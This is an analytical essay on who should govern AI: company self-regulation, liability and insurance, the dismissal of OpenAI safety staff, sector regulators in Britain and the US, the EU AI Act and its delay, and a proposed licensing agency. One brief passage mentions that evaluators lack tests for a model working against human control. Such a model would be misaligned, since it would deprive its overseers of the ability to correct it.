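So outsiders can mostly read the rules but not see how well the company follows them. *Who's in charge here?* (Simon, 2026) quotes Jeff Dunn of the Digital Trust Council as saying that if nobody has validated or audited a company's evaluation, "then it's just a marketing stunt". That seems too harsh, since a company that publishes a false result risks its reputation and perhaps a lawsuit. But METR's reviews of Anthropic showed that an outsider with access to the evidence can reach a noticeably different view of it. Avijit Ghosh, a Hugging Face researcher on the same panel, wanted to go further and let the public report faults. He warned that if society allowed only 20 organisations to evaluate models, it would miss what everybody else might have found.

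Companies use their power to change the rules they set for themselves. In April 2025, OpenAI added a clause to its framework saying that it might adjust its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. In February 2026, Anthropic replaced its 2023 promise to pause if its models' abilities outran its safety measures with a more conditional one. Both companies had a serious reason, since a careful company that stops alone may hand the lead to a careless one. But the public can rely much less on a promise that depends on how competitors behave.

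A usage policy can bind even a very powerful customer, as Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon shows, though the company lost the customer.

### What lawsuits and insurance can do

Thierer would leave companies free to act first and rely mainly on the threat of paying damages to make them careful. Suppose that an AI product has a 1% chance each year of causing an accident that would cost its victims $500 million, so the expected harm is $5 million a year. If the company knows that it would have to pay in full, it will spend $2 million a year on a filter that prevents the accident. No official needs to know that the filter exists, which is the main advantage of liability in a field where companies know more than regulators.

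Insurance can strengthen the effect. An insurer would charge the company at least $5 million a year without the filter and could charge much less with it, so the company can see from its premium how much its carelessness costs. Insurers can also inspect clients, require precautions and learn from the claims of many firms.

All this depends on the company expecting to pay for roughly the harm it does, and there are several reasons why it might not.

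A company may harm many people by a small amount each. If a bank's faulty model overcharges ten million customers by $20 each, the total is $200 million, but it makes no sense for any one of them to hire a lawyer over $20. The usual remedy in the United States is a class action, in which one case covers everyone affected, and Thierer relies on class actions. They work best when the victims know they have lost something, but a person whom a model wrongly turns down for a loan may never find out why.

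The cause of a harm may be hard to prove. For example, 50 patients a year might die of an infection in a group of hospitals, and 60 in the year after the hospitals install a flawed alert. The alert has killed about ten people, but nobody can tell which ten. Each family can show only a one-in-six chance that the alert caused the death. American civil courts generally ask whether the defendant's fault more likely than not caused the harm, so all 60 families could lose and the developer would pay nothing. If a court instead awarded each family a sixth of its loss, the developer would pay the right amount, the equivalent of ten deaths, although 50 families would receive money for deaths the alert didn't cause. Courts have mostly been reluctant to make such awards.

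A disaster may also cost more than the company that causes it is worth. Suppose there is a 1 in 10,000 chance each year of a $500 billion disaster. The expected harm is $50 million a year, so a precaution costing $10 million is worth it for society. But a company worth $20 billion can't lose more than $20 billion, so its own expected loss is only $2 million a year. A company that cared only about money would skip the precaution and go bankrupt if the disaster happened. Ordinary insurance doesn't cover all of the remaining loss, because policies have limits too. When the United States wanted private nuclear power in the 1950s, insurers wouldn't cover the worst accidents, and in 1957 Congress passed the Price–Anderson Act, which combined compulsory insurance with a cap on what the industry would owe.

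AI losses are also harder for insurers to predict than car crashes, which are numerous and mostly independent of each other. A fault in a widely used model could hit thousands of insured firms on the same day, and developers replace models before anyone has collected many years of claims.

Thierer's proposals also leave a gap. He wants to hold users responsible for what they do online and protect intermediaries, such as platforms, from heavy liability for it. That is reasonable for a site hosting reviews. But if courts treated the developer of a general-purpose model as an intermediary, the party best able to fix the model would face much less pressure to do so. Companies can also reduce this pressure through the contracts they write. OpenAI's consumer terms, for example, have capped what it owes a customer at the greater of a year's fees or $100.

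Lawsuits therefore work fairly well as a check on companies when the harm is large enough to sue over, easy to trace and small enough for the company to pay for. That might include a chatbot giving one customer ruinous tax advice, but it would not include the disasters that developers themselves warn about.

### The OpenAI dismissals

Self-regulation also requires people inside a company to sometimes put safety ahead of its commercial interest. In 2024, Jan Leike, a departing head of safety research at OpenAI, wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" and that his team had struggled to get computing power, according to Axios' *OpenAI forced to give safety reassurances as top leaders exit* (2024). A more serious dispute broke out in October 2026, when news emerged that OpenAI had dismissed three safety staff, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang.

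Forlini (2026), in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, reports that Korbak and Balesni had worked on OpenAI's investigation of the Hugging Face break-in. Korbak was also the technical contact for METR, which OpenAI had asked to investigate independently. He said he was told, though not in writing, that he had lost his job over the way he communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job," he wrote. Wang said the company accused her of accessing an executive's email. She said it had given her that access for recruiting and that IT never acted on her request to remove it. Balesni believed the company had fired all three for putting safety above its near-term interests. In a joint letter on October 8, the three denied leaking concerns about how well OpenAI could monitor its new Astra model. They feared that the company might use their dismissal to justify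 reducing METR's access.

OpenAI gives a different account. It said a thorough investigation had found that the three "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information" (CBS News, *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers*, 2026). It told Forlini that it had found a pattern of misconduct, and didn't link the dismissals to METR or the Hugging Face incident. In the statement that ABC News reported, it said the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". It gave no further details.

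Nobody outside the company can tell which account is right. A company has to be able to punish real breaches of confidentiality, especially when it holds dangerous information, and METR had already published a detailed report on the break-in by late August. But the company investigated the matter, judged it and holds the evidence. An invited outside auditor has to rely on staff who can lose their jobs, and those staff may well say less to the next auditor, whichever account is right.

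### When companies act together

If competition puts a careful company at a disadvantage, the obvious answer is for all the companies to be careful together. On September 12, 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, urged the industry in an essay to cooperate in slowing down. Altman, Elon Musk of SpaceXAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind publicly agreed the same day. Six days later, four subscribers to the companies' chatbots sued in federal court in California, as Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026) reports. They want to represent paying subscribers nationwide and allege that the companies made an illegal agreement that would make their subscriptions worth less.

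The subscribers accept that each company may slow down on its own, and that companies may ask the government for rules. In their complaint, quoted in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026), they object to rivals agreeing on "collective restraint" in place of "individual accountability". They trace the coordination to a July statement in which senior employees of several laboratories described "intense competitive pressure" not to slow down alone.

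The companies didn't immediately comment on the suit. In his essay, Amodei had foreseen the problem and asked the government for a narrow waiver covering certain safety conversations. Altman replied that OpenAI would welcome a federal framework but didn't need to wait for a waiver or a law to begin the work. Three executives publicly agreed with a rival's essay, which falls well short of a contract to restrict output, and the plaintiffs may struggle to show that anyone slowed down. But the suit exposes a weakness in the view that companies should decide, because a company that restrains itself alone falls behind its competitors, while agreeing with them to show restraint together may break the law. The plaintiffs are customers using the courts to discipline companies, much as Thierer recommends, though their complaint is that the companies are too cautious.

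Later in September, AI executives signed a voluntary accord at the White House that appears to approve regular meetings on safety standards. Austin (2026), in *AI Governance Is Being Decided Now*, compares this to a soft antitrust waiver, but points out that the government could still threaten to prosecute coordination it disliked. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are also setting up and will fund a Standards Authority for Frontier AI to coordinate pre-release testing and incident reporting. They say they modelled it on the body through which American stockbrokers regulate themselves. Austin objects that nobody would oversee the new authority, whereas a federal agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission, oversees the brokers' body.

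### Altman's "bad things" and the lack of a mandate

In October 2026, Politico's *Decoded* podcast asked Altman how OpenAI's view of new AI rules differed from Anthropic's. He said that "the world should accept some bad things happening for the benefits of this technology". According to Quiroz-Gutierrez, Altman also said he wouldn't severely restrict access to prevent every scam and major hack, because people would do far more good than harm with AI. He said he would accept risks that are bounded and understood, but not catastrophic ones.

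As a general view of technology, this is unsurprising. Societies accept road deaths in return for cars, and Thierer sets the limit on acceptable harm in about the same place. But Daly notes that OpenAI has also called for the key decisions about AI to be made democratically. How much fraud to tolerate in return for wider access looks like one of those decisions, and it involves the same kind of trade-off as the hospital's choice between missed infections and false alarms. Austin objects that nobody elected Altman to make that decision.

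OpenAI's reply is that Altman was defending people's agency to use AI for themselves, which a few cautious laboratories or officials could take away. The company has also supported a California law that requires developers to publish safety frameworks and report any loss of control over a model, and it asked the state to require monitoring during development as well. Amodei goes further and wants a federal regulator, modelled on the one for aviation, that could block or reverse a model's release. So neither company's head claims a right to decide everything himself, and arguing for permissive rules is consistent with asking someone else to write them.

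For now, OpenAI's own judgement largely determines what harm is acceptable. The benefits and harms also fall on different people. A customer who uses a chatbot to start a business gains some agency, but a pensioner who loses her savings to a scammer using the same model does not. She had no say in how the model could be used, through either the usage policy or the market.

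## The view that each sector's regulators and professions should decide

Many people think AI should come under the existing rules of whatever field it enters, because that field's regulators have a public mandate, which an AI developer's chief executive does not. Legislatures created medicines regulators and banking supervisors, told them which harms to prevent and gave them powers to do so.

Their argument has three premises. The first is that the harm AI can do depends on how it is used. A system that recommends the wrong drug dose can kill a patient, while one that recommends the wrong film does little harm. The second is that the bodies overseeing a field know how AI is used there. A hospital inspector knows that nurses stop answering an alert that goes off too often, which an AI specialist may never have seen. The third is that these bodies already have legal powers, experience enforcing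 rules and courts familiar with their cases. A supervisor who doubts a bank's credit model can question the bank next week under powers that are decades old. Professional bodies also hold individuals responsible, so a doctor who could lose her licence has a reason to question what the software recommends.

### Britain's approach since 2023

The British government adopted this argument in March 2023. In its white paper, *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation*, it asked existing regulators to apply five non-binding principles in their own fields, and proposed no AI law or AI regulator. The principles covered safety, transparency, fairness, accountability and people's ability to contest a decision. In one of the paper's examples, a chatbot that sorts customer queries for a clothing shop needs different rules from similar software used in medical diagnosis. Bird & Bird's *Labour’s plans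 for AI regulation in the King’s speech* notes that ministers would consider binding rules for developers of the most capable general-purpose models, but had no plans for them in the short term.

Labour won power in July 2024 after promising such rules but has yet to introduce an AI bill. Jones (2026), of the privacy professionals' association IAPP, noted that the government's legislative programme of May 2026 again did not include one. Lewis Silkin (2026), a law firm, says ministers are adding AI provisions to other bills, such as one on modernising the health service.

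Ministers have sounded less certain since then. In September, a government spokesperson said that nobody should assume existing rules would always be enough (Business Quarter, *UK leaves door open to further AI regulation*, 2026). In October, the government proposed a clause in a cybersecurity bill that would give it broad discretion to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and test their systems (Smith, *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, 2026). By early December, it was putting international agreement ahead of an AI law and hoped to use its 2027 presidency of the G20 to secure that agreement (Business Quarter, *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation*, 2026).

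On December 6, the business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, rejected a law on the most advanced models and said that independent testing before release should not become a legal duty. Constantin (2026), in *Reynolds says UK AI law is ‘not something any one country could pass’*, reports that his main reason was that Britain might lose access to the models. The Labour MP Liam Byrne replied that Parliament can still set terms for AI sold in Britain. So the 2023 approach survives, but more because ministers doubt that Britain can regulate foreign developers than because they think sector rules are sufficient.

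Reynolds's worry counts in favour of sector rules in one respect. A rule that binds a British bank applies to an organisation the state can already inspect and fine, and it gives an American developer little reason to leave the country. The policy writer Anton Leicht has argued for much the same reason that countries without a leading developer should concentrate on how people deploy models.

### One model in many sectors

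The first premise, that harm depends on use, fits the hospital's infection alert well but a general-purpose model less well, because the developer has settled some of the dangers before any deployer chooses a use. Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues (2026), in *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions*, give the example of sexual images of children. Whether a model can produce them depends on its training data and safety training, which affect every product built on the model. A schools regulator can forbid pupils to use such a product but can't fix the underlying model.

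Splitting oversight by sector also makes a shared fault harder to notice. Suppose nine regulators each receive about ten reports of AI errors a month. A developer then releases an update that makes its model slightly worse at reading dates, and each regulator receives 14. If reports arrive independently, chance alone would produce 14 or more in about one month in seven, so no regulator has much reason to investigate. Together they have 126 reports instead of the usual 90. Chance would produce a total that high less than once in a thousand months, so anyone who saw it would know that something had changed. Schwab and colleagues found that none of the twenty jurisdictions they studied had assigned a body to combine such reports.

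### Uses that fall between regulators

The third premise, that sector bodies already have the powers they need, depends on every use of AI falling under some sector body's authority. Suppose a man asks a chatbot whether to stop taking his antidepressants and whether to cash in his pension. Health and finance regulators each have rules for people who give such advice for a living, but the chatbot's developer may say that it sells neither medical nor financial advice.

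Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights called the British rules "patchy and confused" in *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026). Many regulators deal with some of the harms, but no single body coordinates them, so some people who are harmed can't get redress. The committee heard about software that profiled prisoners in ways that disproportionately affected Black and minority ethnic people, and about software that flagged workers for disciplinary action without reasonable cause. A flagged worker might complain to the data protection regulator or go to an employment tribunal, but neither is responsible for checking whether the software works before an employer buys it.

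The committee also objected that developers can too easily pass liability on to deployers, who often have fewer resources and are worse placed to spot the risks. This is a problem for the sector view, because sector regulators and professional bodies mostly have power over deployers. A licensing body can punish a doctor who follows bad advice from a model, but the doctor can't inspect the model, and the developer has no licence that the body could revoke. The committee wants a new oversight body that covers the whole AI supply chain (Woollacott, 2026, *Human rights committee calls for new AI safety law*).

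Regulators' remits can also overlap, so a small firm that sells one product to hospitals and banks has to satisfy two sets of rules. *The Challenges of Balancing AI Compliance and Technological Innovations in Critical Sectors* (Enkhtaivan and Uwaoma, 2026) reviews 45 studies from health care, finance, energy and defence. It identifies fragmented rules and the cost of compliance for smaller firms as two of the three main obstacles to responsible innovation. The review is evidence of what researchers in the field worry about, but it doesn't measure how much the fragmentation costs or test whether a single law would be cheaper.

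### Too few experts, and the risk of capture

Regulators need people who understand AI models as well as the sector they oversee. In a 2026 speech, *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI*, Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said early laws to protect children in factories achieved little because the state couldn't enforce them. In 1833 it created an inspectorate, with four inspectors for thousands of mills. Recent funding for AI oversight has also been modest. In February 2024, the previous government announced £10 million to build regulators' AI skills. Split equally among ten regulators, that would pay for perhaps ten specialists each for one year.

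A regulator short of expertise has to get it from the companies it oversees, which is one route to *regulatory capture*, where a regulator comes to serve the industry instead of the public. The economist George Stigler argued in 1971 that this was the normal result of regulation. One reason is that each firm usually has more at stake than each customer. If weakening a rule would gain five firms £10 million each and cost 25 million customers £2 each, the firms will hire lobbyists and few customers will object. The regulator's staff may also hope for jobs in the industry later. Professions can be captured by their own members. For example, a body of radiologists might resist a good scan-reading tool because it threatens radiologists' incomes.

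British ministers are also asking regulators to give more weight to growth. *UK businesses to get sandboxes, growth duty expands under regulatory reform bill* (Figueiredo, 2026) describes a bill that would strengthen regulators' duty to promote growth and let them temporarily relax rules for AI tests. This could make a regulator slower to refuse a product, though it isn't capture, since elected ministers are asking for it openly. A controlled trial in a real setting is, however, a good way for a regulator to learn how a tool behaves.

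Regulatory capture seems a weaker objection to sector regulation than the shortage of skills, because a single AI regulator could be captured too. A developer that wanted lenient treatment everywhere would have to win over only that one regulator instead of a dozen, although each of the dozen is smaller and easier to outspend.

### Sharing experts and coordinating regulators

Supporters of the sector approach reply that regulators don't each need a full team of AI engineers. One public unit could test models for all of them, and each regulator could then decide what the results mean for its own sector, such as hospitals or banks. Britain's AI Security Institute, which Narayan said employs over a hundred technical experts, is already close to being such a unit. Regulators can also meet regularly to share reports and agree on who handles what. The regulators for competition, communications,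 personal data and financial conduct already do this through the Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum, though the medicines regulator and the schools inspectorate aren't members.

This would deal with most of the skills problem and some of the gaps. In the nine-regulator example, a shared unit that received all the reports would notice the faulty update, but someone would still have to make the developer fix it. Schwab and colleagues point out that the Institute has no statutory mandate and tests only the models that companies choose to submit. It can't order anyone to change a model, and the sector regulators, which do have enforcement powers, mostly can't see inside the models.

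The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth*, published in November 2026, listed ten gaps in British safeguards, including no statutory power to get access to models, no mandatory incident reporting and no power to stop a dangerous system. The inspection clause proposed in October would help with access to models. But Constantin, citing the Guardian, writes that officials fear a new regulator could lose the Institute its early access to American models. If they are right, the shared unit works only as long as the developers are content with it.

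### What American federal documents cover

The United States also leaves much of AI governance to sector bodies. In *Mapping U.S. Federal AI Governance Against Sector Vulnerability*, Hung, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026), a team that includes researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), examined whether federal attention goes to the sectors most at risk. They used an AI model to score how far 684 federal documents on AI, dated January 2020 to January 2026 and including unpassed bills, each covered 14 sectors and 24 risks. A sector counted as covered in detail only if the document clearly described governance measures for it, typically in several sentences. The team compared the scores with a 2025 survey in which 272 experts rated each sector's vulnerability to each risk from 1 to 5 over three anonymous rounds.

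| Sector | Documents mentioning it | Share of all 684 | Documents covering it in detail | Share of mentions in detail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| National security | 415 | 61% | 282 | 68% |
| Public administration | 392 | 57% | 269 | 69% |
| Education | 220 | 32% | 52 | 24% |
| Health care and social assistance | 170 | 25% | 67 | 39% |
| Finance and insurance | 93 | 14% | 36 | 39% |

Finance has the widest gap between how concerned the experts are and how often the documents mention it. The experts' median rating for finance was 5, "extremely vulnerable", for 17 of the 24 risks. Fraud was one of these, yet only 20% of the documents that discuss fraud also mention finance.

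To rank the sectors, Hung and colleagues rescaled the ratings to run from 0 to 1 and subtracted the share of documents on each risk that mention the sector. For finance and fraud, the gap is 1 − 0.2 = 0.8. They then squared the 24 gaps for each sector, averaged them and took the square root, which gives large gaps extra weight. Finance scored highest, and when they also accounted for detail, finance and health care were the top two. The scores are useful only for ranking, because the gap for finance and fraud would reach zero only if every document on fraud mentioned finance, even one about fake charity appeals.

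The coverage of risks is even more uneven. Security weaknesses in AI systems are mentioned in 332 documents, and lack of capability or robustness (the ability to work reliably when conditions change) in 261. Only 36 documents mention greater inequality and worse jobs. Only 21 mention concentrated power and unfairly shared benefits, and just one of those goes into detail. Even the risks mentioned most often mostly get a few sentences. Only 22% of the mentions of security and 27% of those of robustness are detailed. Hung and colleagues suggest that questions of distribution get less attention because people find them hard to agree on. These questions are also hard for sector regulators to address. A bank supervisor can check whether a model treats loan applicants fairly, but it isn't responsible for how much power a few AI companies hold over the whole economy.

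The study's main limitation is that its collection leaves out general law. The federal ban on discrimination in lending, for example, dates from 1974 and applies to a bank's AI model without mentioning AI. Finance and health care have a great deal of such law, so a low number of mentions doesn't prove that regulation is weak, as Hung and colleagues stress. The count for finance should be low if the sector view is right and the old rules already cover AI, because officials would then have little reason to write new documents about AI in banks. It would also be low if officials had neglected the subject. To find out which is true, someone would have to check whether existing financial law deals with each of the 24 risks.

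That explanation works less well for education, which has no federal regulator for teaching software. But some of the 220 mentions may be about teaching people to use AI rather than about AI in the classroom. The counts also give a narrow bill that never passed the same weight as a major executive order, and they leave out the states.

### Where sector rules stand in for an AI law

Schwab and colleagues studied 20 jurisdictions (the European Union and 19 countries and other territories), none of them home to a developer of the most advanced models. They looked for rules on general-purpose AI in four areas: assessing large-scale risks, testing, prohibitions and reporting serious incidents. By July 2026, they had found 382 provisions in 101 laws, guidelines, strategies and bills. Only 22% of the provisions were in binding law. Ninety-seven of the 382, about a quarter, came from documents that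 govern a single sector, and all 97 came from ten of the jurisdictions. Finance had the most, with 21, and health had eight. Education had none, because the guidance for schools didn't deal with harms severe enough to count.

The results for finance support the claim that existing powers matter. All five finance documents were guidance or similar "soft law", and none created a statutory duty. But Schwab and colleagues classed 15 of the 21 provisions as enforceable, because the bodies that issued them had powers over the firms they addressed. A supervisor can question a bank that ignores its guidance without waiting for a legislature to act.

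Something similar can happen outside finance. An expert on Chile told the researchers that the national consumer agency had recommended openness about AI, and that chatbots on Chilean shopping sites now identify themselves as AI, although companies resisted at first. The expert thought that sector authorities could keep up with the technology better than a legislature, but accepted that this was less democratic. The loss of democratic control is probably small when the legislature has already said which harms to prevent. It is larger when AI raises a choice that the legislature never considered, such as how much fraud to accept in return for wider access to a model.

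Only 25 of the 97 sector provisions applied to developers, and only four called for an evaluation of the model itself. Three of those four were from Singapore and one was from Britain, and none was enforceable. Schwab and colleagues conclude that a country gains speed and enforceability by using sector rules but loses reach. Like the MIT study, theirs leaves out older sector law that applies to AI without dealing with it specifically. It also doesn't examine whether anyone follows the rules.

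Regulating AI sector by sector leaves gaps in incident reporting. South Korea has a general AI law, but the country's only provision on reporting serious AI incidents is in voluntary guidelines for financial companies, which don't cover the same failure in a hospital. Other countries rely on older duties to report data breaches or suspicious transactions, so an AI failure that involves neither may not have to be reported. Sector regulators can close some of these gaps themselves. Israel's anti-money-laundering authority, for example, now tells firms to file a report when they suspect that someone has used generative AI or a deepfake. That should help it catch more fraud, but it doesn't make the developer change the model.

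## The view that legislatures should set one law for AI

Most sector regulators lack power over AI developers, but a legislature can create that power. Many people therefore want a *cross-sector law*, one written specifically for AI that applies across fields.

Supporters of a single law also want people to have equal protection wherever AI is used. Suppose the same model wrongly rates a woman as unreliable when she applies for a loan, a job and a place on a training course. A banking supervisor may look into the loan decision, but the employer and the college may have no regulator that checks such software, even though missing out on the job may hurt her most. One law could give her the same rights in all three cases.

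Supporters also care about who makes the rules. Members of a legislature debate a bill in public, vote on the record and can lose their seats over it, while a developer can quickly rewrite its own usage policy. On Locke's or Rousseau's view of authority, a legislature has a better claim to make the rules than a company does, and probably a better claim than a regulator whose mandate is older than the technology. But legislators are rarely AI specialists, so they tend to write general duties and leave the details to others.

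### What the EU's AI Act requires

The European Union's AI Act is the fullest example. It sorts AI mainly by use and adds separate duties for general-purpose models.

| Part of the Act | Example | What it requires | Start |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prohibited uses | Social scoring | Nobody may sell or use the system | February 2025 |
| High-risk uses on a list | Credit scoring, marking exams | Developer and deployer must control the risks | December 2027 (originally August 2026) |
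| High-risk AI in regulated products | Some medical software | Much the same | August 2028 (originally August 2027) |
| Transparency | Chatbots, deepfakes | People must be able to tell that AI is involved | August 2026 |
| General-purpose models | The model behind a chatbot | Developer must document it, and test it if it is very powerful | August 2025 |

The EU Artificial Intelligence Act's *Annex III* lists high-risk uses under eight headings, including education, employment, policing and essential services. The woman's loan, job and course are all on the list, but it has gaps. It covers AI that prices life and health insurance but not car insurance, and software that assesses pupils for a school but not a chatbot that coaches them at home. But anyone can find these gaps by reading the list, and the European Commission can add uses without a new law.

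The EU's AI Act requires every developer of a general-purpose model to document it, adopt a policy for obeying copyright law and publish a summary of the training data. Future of Privacy Forum's *The EU's AI Act* (2025) sets out further duties for developers of models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes when training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. These developers must test their models, partly by attacking them to find weaknesses, and must reduce the risks and report serious incidents. Since August 2026, the Commission has been able to fine a developer 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Schwab and colleagues found no binding duty on developers to evaluate their models in any of the other 19 jurisdictions they studied.

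Scholars disagree about whether these duties change models outside Europe. Schwab and colleagues describe one argument that a developer can sell the same model everywhere and write extra paperwork for European customers. The opposing argument is that the safety measures in the EU's code of practice apply to the model itself, and that making a separate version for each market would cost too much. Each side seems right about different duties. A developer can write a training-data summary for Europe alone, but a refusal trained into a model usually remains when the model is sold elsewhere.

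The Act doesn't apply to systems used only for military, defence or national-security purposes, because the EU's treaties leave national security to its member states. The same model can therefore fall under the Act when a bank uses it but not when an army does. *A gentle and practical overview of the EU AI Act* mentions the exclusion but wrongly says it also covers law enforcement, which has a long entry on the Act's high-risk list.

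### A credit-scoring tool under the Act

A software company that sells a tool for scoring loan applicants by their income and repayment history first has to make sure that the tool isn't banned. The EU Artificial Intelligence Act's *Recital 31* explains that social scoring can lead to bad treatment in settings unrelated to the ones the data came from. A score based on past loans stays within its own setting, but it would come much closer to the ban if it also marked people down for their friends' behaviour on social media.

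The company then has to classify the tool. Evaluating creditworthiness is on the high-risk list, with an exception for detecting financial fraud. A listed system can avoid high-risk status if it only performs a narrow procedural task or does preparatory work for someone else's assessment. But *High-risk AI systems*, a page from the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur, explains that a listed system is always high-risk if it profiles people, and a credit score is a profile of somebody's finances.

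Before selling the tool, the company must assess its risks, check the training data for errors and bias, and write technical documentation. It must also design the tool to keep logs and allow human oversight, and then certify its own work. The recitals of *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July, confirm that of the systems on the list, only biometric ones, such as face recognition, can require an outside assessor. An authority can demand the company's documents later, but no outsider has to see them before the tool starts scoring applicants.

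Under Article 27 of the EU Artificial Intelligence Act, the bank must also study how a credit-scoring tool may affect people's fundamental rights before using it. Most private firms that use high-risk systems don't have to do this. The bank must assign competent staff to oversee the tool, and it must tell applicants that it uses one. According to a recital that the law firm Mishcon de Reya reproduces, it should also tell them that they have a right to an explanation.

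An applicant refused a loan because of the score can use that right. The article, which the data-protection consultancy DATUREX quotes, entitles her to "clear and meaningful explanations" of the tool's role in the decision. An explanation may show her that the bank used the wrong income figure, but the article doesn't entitle her to the loan.

If the bank builds its own scoring tool on a general-purpose model, it also takes on the developer's duties, because it gave the model its high-risk purpose. The model's developer has to supply documentation, but the bank must still vouch for a system it can't fully inspect. The existing financial supervisor usually enforces the rules against banks, so the cross-sector law still depends on sector bodies for much of its enforcement.

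The Act also leaves the bank to choose the cut-off score. If a stricter cut-off prevents 40 defaults but turns away 600 more people who would have repaid, the bank refuses 15 of them for each default it avoids. The Act sets no limit on this ratio. Discrimination law may limit the choice if most of the 600 belong to one ethnic group, but otherwise the bank makes the same kind of value judgement as the hospital does when it sets its alert.

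### The Digital Omnibus and the argument over delay

The amending regulation, known as the Digital Omnibus, came into force on July 27, 2026. It delayed the duties for listed high-risk uses, including credit scoring, from August 2, 2026 to December 2, 2027, and those for high-risk AI in regulated products by a year, to August 2, 2028. It did not change the dates for the existing bans or the duties on general-purpose models, according to *EU AI Act Amendments Enter into Force*, by the law firm Steptoe.

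Supporters of the delay had practical reasons for it. Technical standards were late, and many governments were late in setting up their authorities. Companies are supposed to use the standards to work out what the Act's general duties require, for example how to show that a credit score is accurate enough. The European Union's recitals cite both delays as reasons why keeping the original date would have raised costs too much. The Commission had first proposed linking the start date to the standards being ready. The leasing industry association Leaseurope reported that Parliament and the member states chose fixed dates instead. Fixed dates give companies more certainty but could lead to another delay if the standards are late again.

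Parliament's committees approved the deal by 93 votes to 4, with 15 abstentions, according to Agence Europe's *Provisional agreement on ‘digital omnibus’ gets green light* (2026). Agence Europe's *European Parliament gives final green light to simplification of EU rules* reports that the Greens and the Left saw no need to reopen the Act and said the EU had "yielded to blackmail". Liberal and right-wing groups complained that the Omnibus didn't simplify the rules enough.

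The delay will also have effects long after December 2027. If a company lawfully sells one copy of its scoring tool before that date, it can keep selling the tool without meeting the high-risk duties, as long as the design stays the same. The delay gives developers 16 more months to qualify for this exemption. The exemption may also discourage companies from improving old tools, since redesigning one to remove a bias could trigger the full duties. Tools that need frequent redesign will lose the exemption sooner.

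Elected members required high-risk systems to be accurate enough, but left much of what "enough" means to standards committees, where companies supply many of the experts. Those committees were late, so much of the law had to wait. There was a reasonable case for waiting, because a bank can't follow a standard that doesn't exist, but this dependence on the committees weakens the claim that elected members make the rules.

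The EU took more than three years to pass the Act and about eight months to postpone much of it. In those eight months it also banned AI that makes sexual images of children, or of real people without their consent. The ban has applied since December 2, 2026. A developer can violate it without intending such images if they are a foreseeable and repeatable result and the developer has no reasonable safeguards. The ban directly addresses a problem that a schools regulator couldn't fix, and it shows that a legislature can act quickly when most of its members agree.

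The Omnibus also moved AI in machinery out of most of the Act and back under the machinery rules, which the EU decided were simpler. Those rules must include equivalent requirements by August 2028.

### An agency modelled on a medicines regulator

Some people think a law for AI needs a specialist agency that can keep a dangerous system off the market. The American lawyer Andrew Tutt proposed one in *An FDA for Algorithms* (2017), whose title refers to the Food and Drug Administration. In *Safe before sale* (2023), the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, applied the same idea to general-purpose models.

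A company can't sell a drug until it has tested the drug in stages, given the data to a medicines regulator, and convinced the regulator that the benefits outweigh the risks. An AI agency with similar powers could demand the evidence that METR now sees only with companies' permission. It could also employ specialists whom a dozen sector regulators would otherwise compete to hire.

AI models are harder to approve than medicines. Officials approve a medicine for a stated use, so they can check in a trial whether a pill lowers blood pressure in adults. Doctors sometimes prescribe drugs for untested uses, but nearly every use of a general-purpose model is untested. Evaluators also lack reliable tests for some of the worst risks, such as a model working against human control. An agency that approved models on weak evidence would give them an unearned reputation for safety, but if it demanded strong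 evidence, it might have to refuse them all.

The pace of AI progress makes this worse. The FDA aims to review a standard new drug in about ten months. At the doubling rate METR measured, AI time horizons would grow nearly sevenfold in that time. Some supporters would welcome the wait, but the agency would have to keep updating its tests while companies pressed it for a decision.

An agency could avoid much of the objection by blocking models only for named dangers, such as substantial help in making a biological weapon, and leaving decisions about particular uses to hospitals, banks and their regulators. For now, the US government has rejected even this narrower role. An executive order of June 2, 2026 created voluntary national-security reviews of the most advanced models and ruled out mandatory licensing before release, according to *US AI Security Laws Take Center Stage in 2026* (Mills,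 2026).

### Which American legislature should decide

Americans disagree about whether Congress or state legislatures should write AI law, as well as what it should contain. Under the US Constitution, a valid federal law overrides conflicting state law, a principle known as *pre-emption*. Congress can set a minimum standard, called a floor, and let states add stricter rules, or it can set a ceiling that bars them from doing so.

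The states legislated first. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes laws in California, New York and Illinois that require transparency, safety frameworks and incident reports from developers of the most powerful models. It calls mandatory transparency the right starting point because the technology changes faster than detailed rules can. California's law covers models that took more than 10²⁶ calculations to train, ten times the EU's threshold, and limits penalties to $1 million per violation. The EU can fine developers up to 3% of annual sales, which would be €900 million for a developer with sales of €30 billion.

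When a developer publishes a safety framework to comply with California law, everyone can read it, so people in Ohio benefit from a law that neither they nor their legislators voted on. Supporters of pre-emption say that national rules should come from a national legislature, and that companies can't reasonably follow 50 different laws. Opponents reply that overriding state laws before Congress has passed a good substitute would leave people with less protection.

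In 2025, the House of Representatives passed a ten-year ban on state AI laws as part of a budget bill. The Senate removed the ban by 99 votes to 1. That December, President Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court, but a president can't repeal a state law by order.

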